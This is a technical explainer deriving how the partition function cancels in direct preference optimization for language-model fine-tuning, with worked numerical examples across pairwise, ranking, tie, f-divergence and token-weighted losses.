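# How the partition function cancels in direct preference optimization, and when it does not

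## What was known before 2023: the optimal policy, its normalizer and models of preference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score responses roughly as human judges would, then adjust the language model by trial and error until its responses score highly. DPO replaces both steps by fitting the language model directly to the comparisons, with a loss of the kind used for ordinary classification.

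The best policy that RLHF could reach has a known formula. The formula divides by a normalizer, or partition function, Z(x), which adds up a term for every text the model could write. Nobody can compute this sum for a real language model. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, and direct preference optimization relies on this cancellation.

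In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to build open-source versions of RLHF when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023. He says it took until about the autumn for people to find data and settings that made DPO work. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed. Most of the mathematics was older than the paper. Control theorists and roboticists already had the formula for the optimal policy and several ways of handling its normalizer, and statisticians had been modelling paired comparisons for decades.

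### The objective

A prompt x is the text that a language model is given to answer, and a response y is a complete answer. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). The model is thus a policy, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over all possible responses. Training starts from a fixed model, the reference policy π_ref, usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. A reward r(x,y) is a number that rates how good response y is as an answer to prompt x.

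*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why maximizing expected reward alone makes a language model lose its variety, even when the reward is perfect. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on several if they tie. The paper calls this distribution collapse and lists translation, summarization, story generation and dialogue among the tasks where researchers had observed it as a loss of fluency and diversity. Better exploration does not prevent the collapse, because the collapsed policy is the true optimum of that objective.

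RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of two distributions under the first of them:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With a positive weight β on the charge, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

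where E_{y∼π} is the average over responses drawn from π. Training averages J over many prompts. As long as the policy can answer each prompt independently of the others, one may solve the problem prompt by prompt, and the derivation below does that. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty besides diversity. A learned reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it was trained on, and a policy that wanders far from π_ref will produce text on which the scores mean little.

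A small example shows the trade-off between reward and divergence. Suppose that prompt x1 has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and β = 1. The reference policy itself has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1 and zero divergence, so J = 1.1. Always answering B gives a reward of 2, but the divergence is log(1/0.3) = 1.204, so J = 0.796, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged. Some policy between these two has a higher J than either.

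### Deriving the optimum

The derivation takes four lines. Rafailov and colleagues give it in an appendix, and Lambert goes through it more slowly. The first move is to write the divergence out as an average, so that the whole objective becomes a single expectation under π:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Next, take −β outside and use the fact that r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β):

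J(π) = −β E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

This is very nearly a KL divergence. It is the average log ratio of π to something else, and the something else is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The trouble is that these rescaled numbers do not sum to one, so they are not a distribution. Dividing by their total repairs that. Define

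Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β )

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Now π* is a proper distribution, and Z(x) π*(y|x) can stand in for the denominator in the expression for J. The factor Z(x) comes out of the logarithm as a separate term. It does not vary with y, so averaging over y leaves it unchanged:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term contains π. Gibbs' inequality finishes the argument: a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical. (The proof is short. Since log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, the average of log(π*/π) under π is at most the average of π*/π − 1, which is at most zero.) So the unique best policy is π = π*, and the value it reaches is

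V(x) = β log Z(x)

The highest score that any policy can get on the prompt, V(x), is therefore β times the logarithm of the normalizer. Every other policy scores below V(x) by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

For the three-response prompt the numbers are as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 0.360 |
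| B | 0.3 | 2 | 7.389 | 2.217 | 0.587 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.053 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | 3.776 | 1.000 |

So Z(x1) = 3.776, and V(x1) = log 3.776 = 1.329. We get the same value by taking the optimal policy's expected reward, 1.534, and subtracting its divergence from the reference, 0.205. The reference policy's value of 1.1 is 0.229 below this optimum, and that gap equals its divergence from π*. The policy that always answers B is 0.533 below the optimum.

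Response A loses probability (from 0.5 to 0.36) although its reward is positive. A response gains probability if its exp(r/β) is above the average under the reference policy, which is Z(x), and loses probability if it is below. For A, exp(r/β) is 2.718 and Z(x) is 3.776. Because the optimal probability of each response depends on Z(x), calculating it exactly for even one response requires the sum over all of them.

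The optimal policy depends strongly on β, but the derivation gives no way to choose it. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy for x1 is about (0.182, 0.808, 0.010), and at β = 10 it is about (0.494, 0.327, 0.179), which is close to the reference. V(x) rises to the largest available reward as β shrinks towards zero, and falls to the expected reward of the reference policy, here 1.1, as β grows.

The result can also be read as Bayesian inference, which shows how old it is. Korbak and colleagues treat π_ref as a prior belief about what text to write and exp(r/β) as evidence in favour of each text, so π* is the posterior and Z is the probability of the evidence. With β = 1, the penalized objective is then the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds log Z and equals it only at the true posterior. The same identity appears in work on "control as inference", which treats choosing actions as statistical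 inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it again for sequences of agent states and notes that the argument is mathematically the one that justifies variational inference in general. Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, but the formula for π* holds whether or not one accepts that interpretation.

### Why nobody sums over all texts

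With three responses, Z(x) can be computed on a pocket calculator. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000^100 different responses of exactly 100 tokens, a number with 470 digits, and many real responses are far longer. Each term of the sum needs a probability from the reference policy and a score from the reward model. Computing a single term is easy and gives that response's weight before normalization. There are too many terms to compute the total, which is needed to turn the weight into a probability.

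Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses drawn from π_ref, so it can be estimated by scoring a sample of responses instead of enumerating them all. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating Z(x) still takes a lot of computation, and that this makes the formula for π* hard to use in practice. When β is small, the exponential gives so much weight to high rewards that a few rare responses can dominate the average, and a modest sample will usually miss them.

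One can also sample from π* without knowing Z(x). The simplest decoding-time method that Korbak and colleagues discuss is filtering, or rejection sampling, in which the original model writes responses until one is acceptable. A graded version works for x1. It draws a response from the reference policy and keeps it with probability exp(r − 2), where 2 is the highest reward. It always keeps B, keeps A 37 per cent of the time and C 14 per cent, and the kept responses follow the optimal policy exactly. Overall it keeps about 51 per cent of draws, which is Z(x1) divided by e², so the normalizer now affects how many draws are needed. For long texts and small β, the share kept can be tiny, and the sampling must be repeated for every query because the method does not train a model.

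### Training without the normalizer

Researchers who wanted a trained policy had two main ways of getting one, and neither required an exact Z(x).

The first was weighted imitation. Instead of minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), turn the divergence round and minimize KL(π* ‖ π). The optimum is the same if the policy is flexible enough, and the problem becomes that of maximizing

( 1 / Z(x) ) E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp(r(x,y)/β) log π(y|x) ]

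This is ordinary maximum-likelihood training on samples from the reference policy, with each sample weighted by its exponentiated reward. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used a similar method to teach robot arms. They weighted each recorded motor command by an exponential transformation of its reward and divided by the sum of those weights. Because that sum covered only the recorded commands, they did not have to sum over all possible commands. On a simulated arm with three joints, about two hours of real-time training produced commands almost identical to the analytic solution. After running for about six hours, a simulated seven-joint arm followed its target paths nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum.

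Advantage-weighted regression, from 2019, replaced the reward with the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy achieves on average from the same state. (In robotics a state s plays the part of the prompt and an action that of the response.) The correctly weighted objective again has a factor 1/Z(s) for each state, and the method leaves it out. *AWAC* (2020), a method for combining recorded robot data with further practice, also omits the factor, but reports a test of including it. Estimating the normalizer from ten sampled actions for each element of a training batch generally made performance worse, "perhaps because errors in the estimation" outweighed the benefit of the correction. This was one experiment on robotic manipulation with a small sample, and the explanation is offered as a guess, so it is weak evidence that a good estimate would not help.

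*AWAC* also gives a reason why the omission may be harmless. The factor 1/Z(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it changes how much each state counts in training but not the ranking of actions within a state. For a language model, suppose every response to prompt x2 had a reward 2 points higher than its counterpart for x1. Z(x2) would then be e², or about 7.4, times Z(x1). Dropping the divisor would make x2 count 7.4 times as much in training, though the best policy for each prompt would not change. This does no harm if the model has enough capacity to fit both prompts, but a model that has to trade one off against the other will favour x2 for no good reason.

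*Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which appeared a few months after DPO, reports that all earlier methods of this weighted kind left out the normalizer, and does the same. It argues that any weighting of the states works if it covers the right ones, so restoring the exact weights would gain nothing, while estimating Z(s) would add instability.

The second way, and the one that RLHF took, was to optimize J(π) directly by policy gradient. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the trainer computes the penalized reward

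r(x,y) − β ( log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) )

for that one response. An algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes responses with a high penalized reward more likely. Every quantity in the formula belongs to a response that the model has actually written, and Z(x) appears nowhere. The price is the machinery. Rafailov and colleagues point to the several models that training involves and to the cost of sampling from the policy inside the training loop.

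Subtracting the normalizing term V(x) from the reward is optional here, because it shifts the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount and so leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But Rafailov and colleagues observe that without some such subtraction, the gradient estimates can have high variance, which makes learning unstable. Some implementations train an additional network to predict the amount to subtract, but this can be hard to optimize. Others subtract the reward of a human-written answer, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as essentially a single-sample estimate of the normalizing term.

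### Models of preference

All of these methods take the reward as given. An engineer can write down a reward for a robot arm, but no formula exists for the quality of a summary or a piece of advice. People are also better at comparing two answers than at scoring one or writing an ideal one, so RLHF collects comparisons and infers the reward from them. Korbak and colleagues note that pairs of annotators agreed only 68 and 72 per cent of the time in two well-known RLHF projects from 2020 and 2022. The inference has to allow for this disagreement, so it needs a rule that turns rewards into probabilities of preference.

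The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 in a paper on experiments with paired comparisons. Each item has a strength, and the chance that it wins is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its reward, then

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = exp(r(x,y1)) / ( exp(r(x,y1)) + exp(r(x,y2)) ) = σ( r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) )

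where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Judges of the three responses to x1 would prefer B to A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and B to C with probability σ(2) = 0.881. To fit a reward model, developers choose the rewards that make the recorded judgements most probable, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), with y_w the response the judge preferred and y_l the other. That people choose in this way is an assumption. Among other things, it rules out circular preferences (A usually beats B, B usually beats C, C usually beats A), since no three numbers can each exceed the next in a circle.

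The Plackett–Luce model, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, extends the rule to rankings. The judge picks a favourite from all K responses, each with probability proportional to its strength, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on down:

P(y1, then y2, …, then yK | x) = Π_{k=1..K} [ exp(r(x,yk)) / Σ_{j=k..K} exp(r(x,yj)) ]

For the ranking B, A, C, the probability of choosing B first is 7.389/11.107 = 0.665, and the probability of then choosing A over C is 2.718/3.718 = 0.731, so the ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

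Statisticians have long known that both models determine rewards only up to an additive constant. Adding the same constant c to every reward multiplies every strength by e^c in both the numerator and the denominator, so no probability changes. Rewards of (1, 2, 0) and (101, 102, 100) predict the same choices and rankings, and no number of comparisons could distinguish them. Since judges compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention, for instance by requiring the strengths to sum to a fixed number, because without some such constraint the data do not determine a unique set of estimates. Developers of reward models did something similar when they shifted the scores to average zero over the data set, although Rafailov and colleagues report that the purpose was to reduce variance.

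## The 2023 derivation: how the normalizer cancels in pairs and rankings

To derive DPO, one writes each reward in terms of the policy. Every reward for a given prompt then contains the same term, V(x) = β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Adding the same term to every reward for a prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor the preference probabilities, so V(x) drops out of the preference model.

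### From the policy back to the reward

RLHF starts from a reward and searches for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward instead. Taking logarithms gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward is the log ratio of the optimal policy plus V(x). This step is exact and requires only that π_ref give every response a positive probability, as a typical language model does. The numbers below are for the three-response prompt x1, with β = 1 and V(x1) = 1.329.

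| Response | Optimal / reference probability | Log ratio | Log ratio + V(x1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.720 | −0.329 | 1.000 | 1 |
| B | 1.957 | 0.671 | 2.000 | 2 |
| C | 0.265 | −1.329 | 0.000 | 0 |

Recovering the reward of a single response still requires V(x), and therefore the sum over all texts, but recovering the difference between two rewards requires neither. B's log ratio exceeds A's by 0.671 + 0.329 = 1, and B's reward exceeds A's by the same amount.

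### Pairs and the DPO loss

Write ℓ(y) for the log ratio of response y, so that r(x,y) = ℓ(y) + V(x). Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = exp(ℓ(y1) + V(x)) / ( exp(ℓ(y1) + V(x)) + exp(ℓ(y2) + V(x)) )

An exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(V(x)) is a factor of the numerator and of both terms below it:

= exp(V(x)) exp(ℓ(y1)) / ( exp(V(x)) [ exp(ℓ(y1)) + exp(ℓ(y2)) ] )

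The factor divides out:

= exp(ℓ(y1)) / ( exp(ℓ(y1)) + exp(ℓ(y2)) )

Dividing top and bottom by exp(ℓ(y1)) leaves the logistic function:

= 1 / ( 1 + exp(ℓ(y2) − ℓ(y1)) ) = σ( ℓ(y1) − ℓ(y2) )

The rewards gave a probability of 0.731 that a judge prefers B to A, and the log ratios give the same value, 1.957/(1.957 + 0.720) = 0.731. The probability that the policy writes B rather than A is only 0.587/(0.587 + 0.360) = 0.620. It is lower because the reference policy favours A, and the log ratio removes that effect.

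Since the preference probability now contains only policies, one can fit a policy to recorded judgements directly. Replace the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and make the judgements as probable as possible. This is the DPO loss:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

where the average runs over the data set and y_w is again the preferred response. Each comparison requires four numbers: the log probabilities of two responses under two models. The reference model does not change, so its two can be computed once, before training. The trainer never samples from the policy.

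Training starts at π = π_ref, where both log ratios are zero and every comparison costs log 2 = 0.693. If judges compare only A and B, the average loss can fall to 0.582 and no further, because they disagree 27 per cent of the time and no policy can predict which judge will be the exception. The gradient for one comparison is

−β σ( ℓ(y_l) − ℓ(y_w) ) [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

so a training step raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and moves it most when the current log ratios put the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues also tried the update without the weight σ(ℓ(y_l) − ℓ(y_w)) and report that the model's text could degenerate.

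*f-PO* (2024) points out that the derivation assumes an optimal policy, which a model early in training is not. This is a fair caution about what the trained model has achieved, but the loss is still valid because every policy is optimal for at least one reward, its own log ratio. With that reward the normalizer is Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = 1, so V(x) = 0 and the log ratio leaves out no term. The loss therefore measures, at every step, how well the reward implied by the current policy predicts the judgements. The policy becomes optimal for the judges' own reward only if the fit succeeds.

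In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it competitive with RLHF. When the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Human raters comparing the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. These tests covered only small models and a few tasks. DPO and PPO have the same optimum, so the differences come from how well each method reaches it and are not evidence about the algebra.

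### Rankings

V(x) also drops out of every stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking. The probability of choosing yk at stage k is

exp(ℓ(yk) + V(x)) / Σ_{j=k..K} exp(ℓ(yj) + V(x)) = exp(ℓ(yk)) / Σ_{j=k..K} exp(ℓ(yj))

The factor exp(V(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator at each stage, so it cancels however many terms there are. Multiplying the stage probabilities gives a ranking probability that depends only on log ratios, and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss for rankings.

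For the ranking B, A, C, the probability of choosing B first is 1.957/(1.957 + 0.720 + 0.265) = 0.665. The probability of then choosing A over C is 0.720/(0.720 + 0.265) = 0.731. Their product is 0.486, the same as the probability calculated from the rewards. The denominators are also normalizers, but they sum over only the small set of K responses that the judge saw, whereas Z(x) sums over every text the model could write.

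### Which losses remove V(x)

Neither proof relied on the particular shape of the logistic function. Take any loss L that depends on the rewards r1, …, rK of K responses to one prompt. V(x) disappears from it if

L(r1 + c, …, rK + c) = L(r1, …, rK) for every number c

Each reward equals ℓ(yk) + V(x), so setting c = V(x) in the condition shows that L has the same value when the log ratios replace the rewards. Setting c = −r1 shows that such a loss depends only on the differences rk − r1. A loss that fails the condition changes its value for some c, and because V(x) is unknown, we can't tell whether dropping V(x) is harmless. All K responses must also answer the same prompt, because the difference between rewards for two prompts contains V(x1) − V(x2), which is generally not zero.

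The step from reward differences to log-ratio differences comes from the KL-penalized objective alone. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that this step does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so other losses can use the difference Δ = ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l). Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that three methods average f(Δ) over the comparisons, with a different f for each. DPO uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−Δ)), SLiC (2023) uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − Δ), and identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss (Δ − 1)².

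| Δ | DPO, logistic | SLiC, hinge | IPO, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0 | 4 |

V(x) is absent from all three losses, but they affect the policy differently. The logistic loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows, the hinge loss stays flat once the lead exceeds 1, and the squared loss penalizes a lead that is too large. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO to address the case where one response always wins. Bradley–Terry can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β.

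IPO also replaces the reward. Azar and colleagues define the reward of a response as the probability that it is preferred to a randomly drawn alternative, which makes sense even if judges do not follow Bradley–Terry. The optimal policy has the usual exponential form, so Z(x) cancels in the ratio of two of its probabilities, and the squared loss follows from that ratio. If the alternatives for x1 come from the reference policy, A is preferred with probability 0.477 and B with probability 0.692. At β = 1 the ideal value of Δ for B against A is therefore 0.215, whereas RLHF's reward would make it 1, so IPO leads to a different policy from RLHF's even though its loss removes V(x) correctly. Azar and colleagues' version of the loss has a target of one half instead of 1, which amounts to a different scale for β.

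When numerical rewards are available, one can skip the preference model. REBEL, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits the difference in log ratios to the difference in rewards:

( [ℓ(y1) − ℓ(y2)] − [r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)] )²

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) lists REBEL and DPO among the methods that use relative signals to eliminate Z(x). It counts the reliance on relative signals as a limitation, because a pair of responses with rewards 9 and 10 produces the same target as a pair with rewards 0 and 1. REBEL keeps the size of the reward difference, which a bare preference judgement discards, but it still did worse than DPO in the paper's tests on LeetCode programming exercises, where the reward is the share of tests passed. The average pass rate rose from 20.9 per cent for the starting model to 26.1 per cent with REBEL and 30.2 per cent with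 DPO.

### Weighted sums and groups

Many losses combine rewards by weighting and adding them. For responses y1, …, yK to one prompt,

Σ_i w_i r(x,yi) = Σ_i w_i ℓ(yi) + V(x) Σ_i w_i

so V(x) vanishes if the weights sum to zero. *GVPO* (2025) builds a training method on this condition, and its successor, *GVPO++* (2026), still relies on it. A pair is the case with weights 1 and −1. For x1, weights of −0.5, 1 and −0.5 on A, B and C give 1.5 whether one adds up rewards or log ratios. With a weight of 1 on B and nothing on the others, the rewards give 2 and the log ratios 0.671, and the gap is V(x1).

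There are two ways to misapply the condition. The weights must sum to zero for each prompt separately, because a batch with weight 1 on a response to x1 and −1 on a response to x2 retains V(x1) − V(x2). And if the weights are themselves computed from the rewards, that computation must also be unaffected by a shift. Subtracting the group's mean reward meets both requirements:

w_i = r(x,yi) − (1/K) Σ_j r(x,yj)

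Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) weights responses in this way. It is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. For x1, the mean reward is 1 and the weights are 0, 1 and −1. The log ratios, whose mean is −0.329, give the same weights. The mean reward differs from V(x1), but this does not affect the weights, because subtracting the mean removes any quantity shared by the whole group. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the weights sum to zero. It also shows that if the rewards are independent with variance s², each weight has variance s²(K − 1)/K and any two weights have covariance −s²/K. When all K responses earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if all the responses are excellent.

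A regression on whole groups can use the fact that r(x,y) − ℓ(y) equals V(x) for every response when π is optimal. The difference is then 1.329 for each of A, B and C. Under the reference policy, the log ratios are zero, so the three values are 1, 2 and 0. We can therefore train the policy by reducing the variance of this difference among responses to the same prompt, without knowing V(x). If the variance over all responses reaches zero, the policy is π*, because only one value of the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. With two responses, the variance is a quarter of REBEL's squared error.

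This idea was published before DPO. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (February 2023) trains networks to build schedules for computation graphs, where each graph has a different log Z. Using an extra network to predict log Z worked poorly when its value varied widely across graphs. The paper instead computes an implied value of log Z from each trajectory (one complete sequence of construction steps) and minimizes the variance of these values across trajectories for the same graph.

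### Ties

Judges often find two responses equally good, and Bradley–Terry has no place for that verdict. Chen and colleagues took two extensions of the model from the statistical literature. Both start from the strengths s1 = exp(r(x,y1)) and s2 = exp(r(x,y2)), and each has a parameter ν that sets how common ties are. In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967,

P(y1 wins) = s1 / (s1 + ν s2)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) s1 s2 / [ (s1 + ν s2)(s2 + ν s1) ]

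and in the Davidson model, from 1970,

P(y1 wins) = s1 / ( s1 + s2 + 2ν √(s1 s2) )

P(tie) = 2ν √(s1 s2) / ( s1 + s2 + 2ν √(s1 s2) )

A shift in the rewards multiplies both strengths by the same factor. This factor appears squared in both the numerator and denominator of the Rao–Kupper tie formula, and once in each for the other three formulas. It therefore cancels in all four, so exponentiated log ratios can replace the strengths. With ν = 3, the Rao–Kupper model gives B a 0.475 probability of beating A, 0.109 of losing and 0.415 of tying, whether calculated from the rewards or the log ratios.

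Chen and colleagues tested the two models on translation and summarization. For Chinese–English translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in quality formed a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Ordinary DPO, which has to treat one member of a tied pair as the winner, did worse when the tied pairs were included. Including them did not reduce quality with the two tie-aware losses. Tied pairs also kept the model closer to the reference policy, as expected, because the tie-aware losses on a tied pair are lowest when its log ratios are equal, as they already are under the reference policy.

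### Other divergences

The logarithm in the log ratio comes from the KL divergence, so a different penalty might be expected to spoil the cancellation. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) shows that for many penalties it survives. The f-divergences are a family of measures of the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The divergence used so far, the reverse KL, has f(u) = u log u. Exchanging the two distributions gives the forward KL, with f(u) = −log u.

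Maximizing E[r] − β D_f over probability distributions involves two constraints. The probabilities must sum to one, which brings in a multiplier λ(x), and none may be negative, which brings in a multiplier α(x,y) ≥ 0 for each response. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x,y) = β f′( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ(x) − α(x,y)

The multiplier λ(x) takes the place of V(x). It comes from a constraint shared by all responses to the prompt, so it is the same for each of them and cancels in any difference. (For the reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1 and V(x) = λ(x) + β.) The other multiplier, α(x,y), varies with the response and could prevent the cancellation, but it is zero for every response to which the optimal policy gives positive probability. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) states that f′ must be invertible and that its domain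 must exclude zero. For the reverse KL, the forward KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and α-divergences with α between 0 and 1, f′ falls to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so the optimal policy gives every response positive probability. Then α(x,y) = 0 everywhere, and replacing each β log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with β f′(π/π_ref) gives the new loss.

With the forward KL and β = 1, the optimal policy for x1 is (0.331, 0.589, 0.080), and λ(x1) is 2.509. The derivative f′(u) = −1/u is −0.509 for B and −1.509 for A, so the difference is 1, as it should be. This policy differs from DPO's target, (0.360, 0.587, 0.053), because the penalty is different.

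The penalty f(u) = (u − 1)²/2, half the chi-squared divergence, does not meet the requirement, since f′(u) = u − 1 is finite at zero. For x1 with β = 1, the optimum is (0.4375, 0.5625, 0), so the policy gives C zero probability, and α(x1,C) = 0.125. The difference in f′ between B and A is still 1. Between B and C it is 1.875, although their rewards differ by 2, so a loss built on f′ would imply that judges prefer B to C 86.7 per cent of the time instead of 88.1 per cent.

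*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* writes the optimal policy for a general f as π_ref (f′)⁻¹(r/β) divided by a normalizer. That form is correct for the reverse KL, where subtracting a constant from the reward is equivalent to dividing the policy by a constant. In general, the constant must be subtracted inside the inverse function, as (f′)⁻¹((r − λ(x))/β), and this additive form allows the cancellation.

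### Weighted tokens and normalized lengths

The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, each counted once. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, count important tokens more heavily. They score a response by

β Σ_t w_t log( π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) )

where y_t is token t, y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and the weights w_t average 1 over the response. They then assume that the reward equals this score plus β log Z(x), with a Z(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and cancel it as in DPO. Whether they may do so depends on how the weights are set.

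Suppose first that each w_t depends only on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Choosing the next token is then a small version of the original problem, with penalty strength β w_t. Each possible token has as its reward the best value that the policy can still reach after writing it. The inversion applies to this small problem, so at every step

value after y_t − value before y_t = β w_t log( π*(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) )

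Summing these equations over the whole response cancels the intermediate values. The value after the last token is the reward r(x,y), and the value before the first token depends only on the prompt. The reward is therefore the weighted score plus a prompt-only term. This term is generally not the β log Z(x) in Huang and colleagues' formula, but it still cancels exactly when responses to the same prompt are compared. A rule that gives earlier tokens more weight based on their position qualifies as long as it does not depend on the final length.

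Dividing by length breaks this condition, because the policy does not know the final length while it writes. Let w(y) = 1/|y| multiply the whole log ratio, where |y| is the number of tokens. Maximizing the objective with this penalty, again with a multiplier λ(x) for the sum of the probabilities, gives

r(x,y) = β w(y) log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β w(y) + λ(x)

In ordinary DPO, w(y) is 1, so the middle term is the constant β and cancels. With length normalization, the difference between two responses keeps a remainder, β(1/|y1| − 1/|y2|), whose size depends on the response lengths in the data. Huang and colleagues set β = 2 when they tested a length-normalized variant. At that value, responses of 357 and 366 tokens, the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses in one of their data sets, leave a negligible remainder of 0.00014. Responses of 10 and 100 tokens leave 0.18, which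 is enough to move a predicted preference from 50 to 54.5 per cent.

The main method of Huang and colleagues departs further from the exact case. They show both responses to the reference model, ask which is better, and take the token weights from the model's attention, the internal scores for how much each token contributes to its answer. A token's weight can therefore depend on later tokens and on the other response. Because the same text gets different weights when it is paired with a different response, a sum over all texts has no single value for the prompt, and "Z(x)" in the derivation is not well defined.

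Huang and colleagues concede in their appendices that the weighted objective has no exact closed-form solution and is not a proper KL divergence. They bound the distance between their approximate policy and the true optimum, and this bound shrinks as the weights become equal. But in one data set, the largest weight in a preferred response averages 0.124, and such responses average 269 tokens, so the heaviest token counts about 33 times as much as it would under equal weights. With weights that uneven, the bound constrains the policies only if no token's log ratio exceeds about 0.00003; otherwise, any two policies satisfy it.

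The method can still work as a heuristic. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, from DPO's 49.0 per cent to 60.8. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, it scored slightly lower than DPO, at 52.1 per cent against 54.0. Since the derivation does not hold for these weights, the gains must come from the weighting itself, and the theory does not guarantee them on other data.

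### Preference models that keep V(x)

A slip in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix shows why the Plackett–Luce model needs the exponential. The text describes people as choosing a response with probability proportional to its reward, but the formula beneath it uses the exponential of the reward. Taken literally, the text would give B a probability of 2/(2 + 1) = 0.667 against A. Adding 100 to both rewards would change this to 102/203 = 0.502, so the model fails the condition. Using the log ratios without V(x1) as the rewards gives 0.671/(0.671 − 0.329) = 1.96, which is not a probability. Multiplying both rewards by the same number doesn't affect a model based on raw rewards, but V(x) is added to the rewards. The exponential turns this addition into a multiplication, so V(x) cancels.

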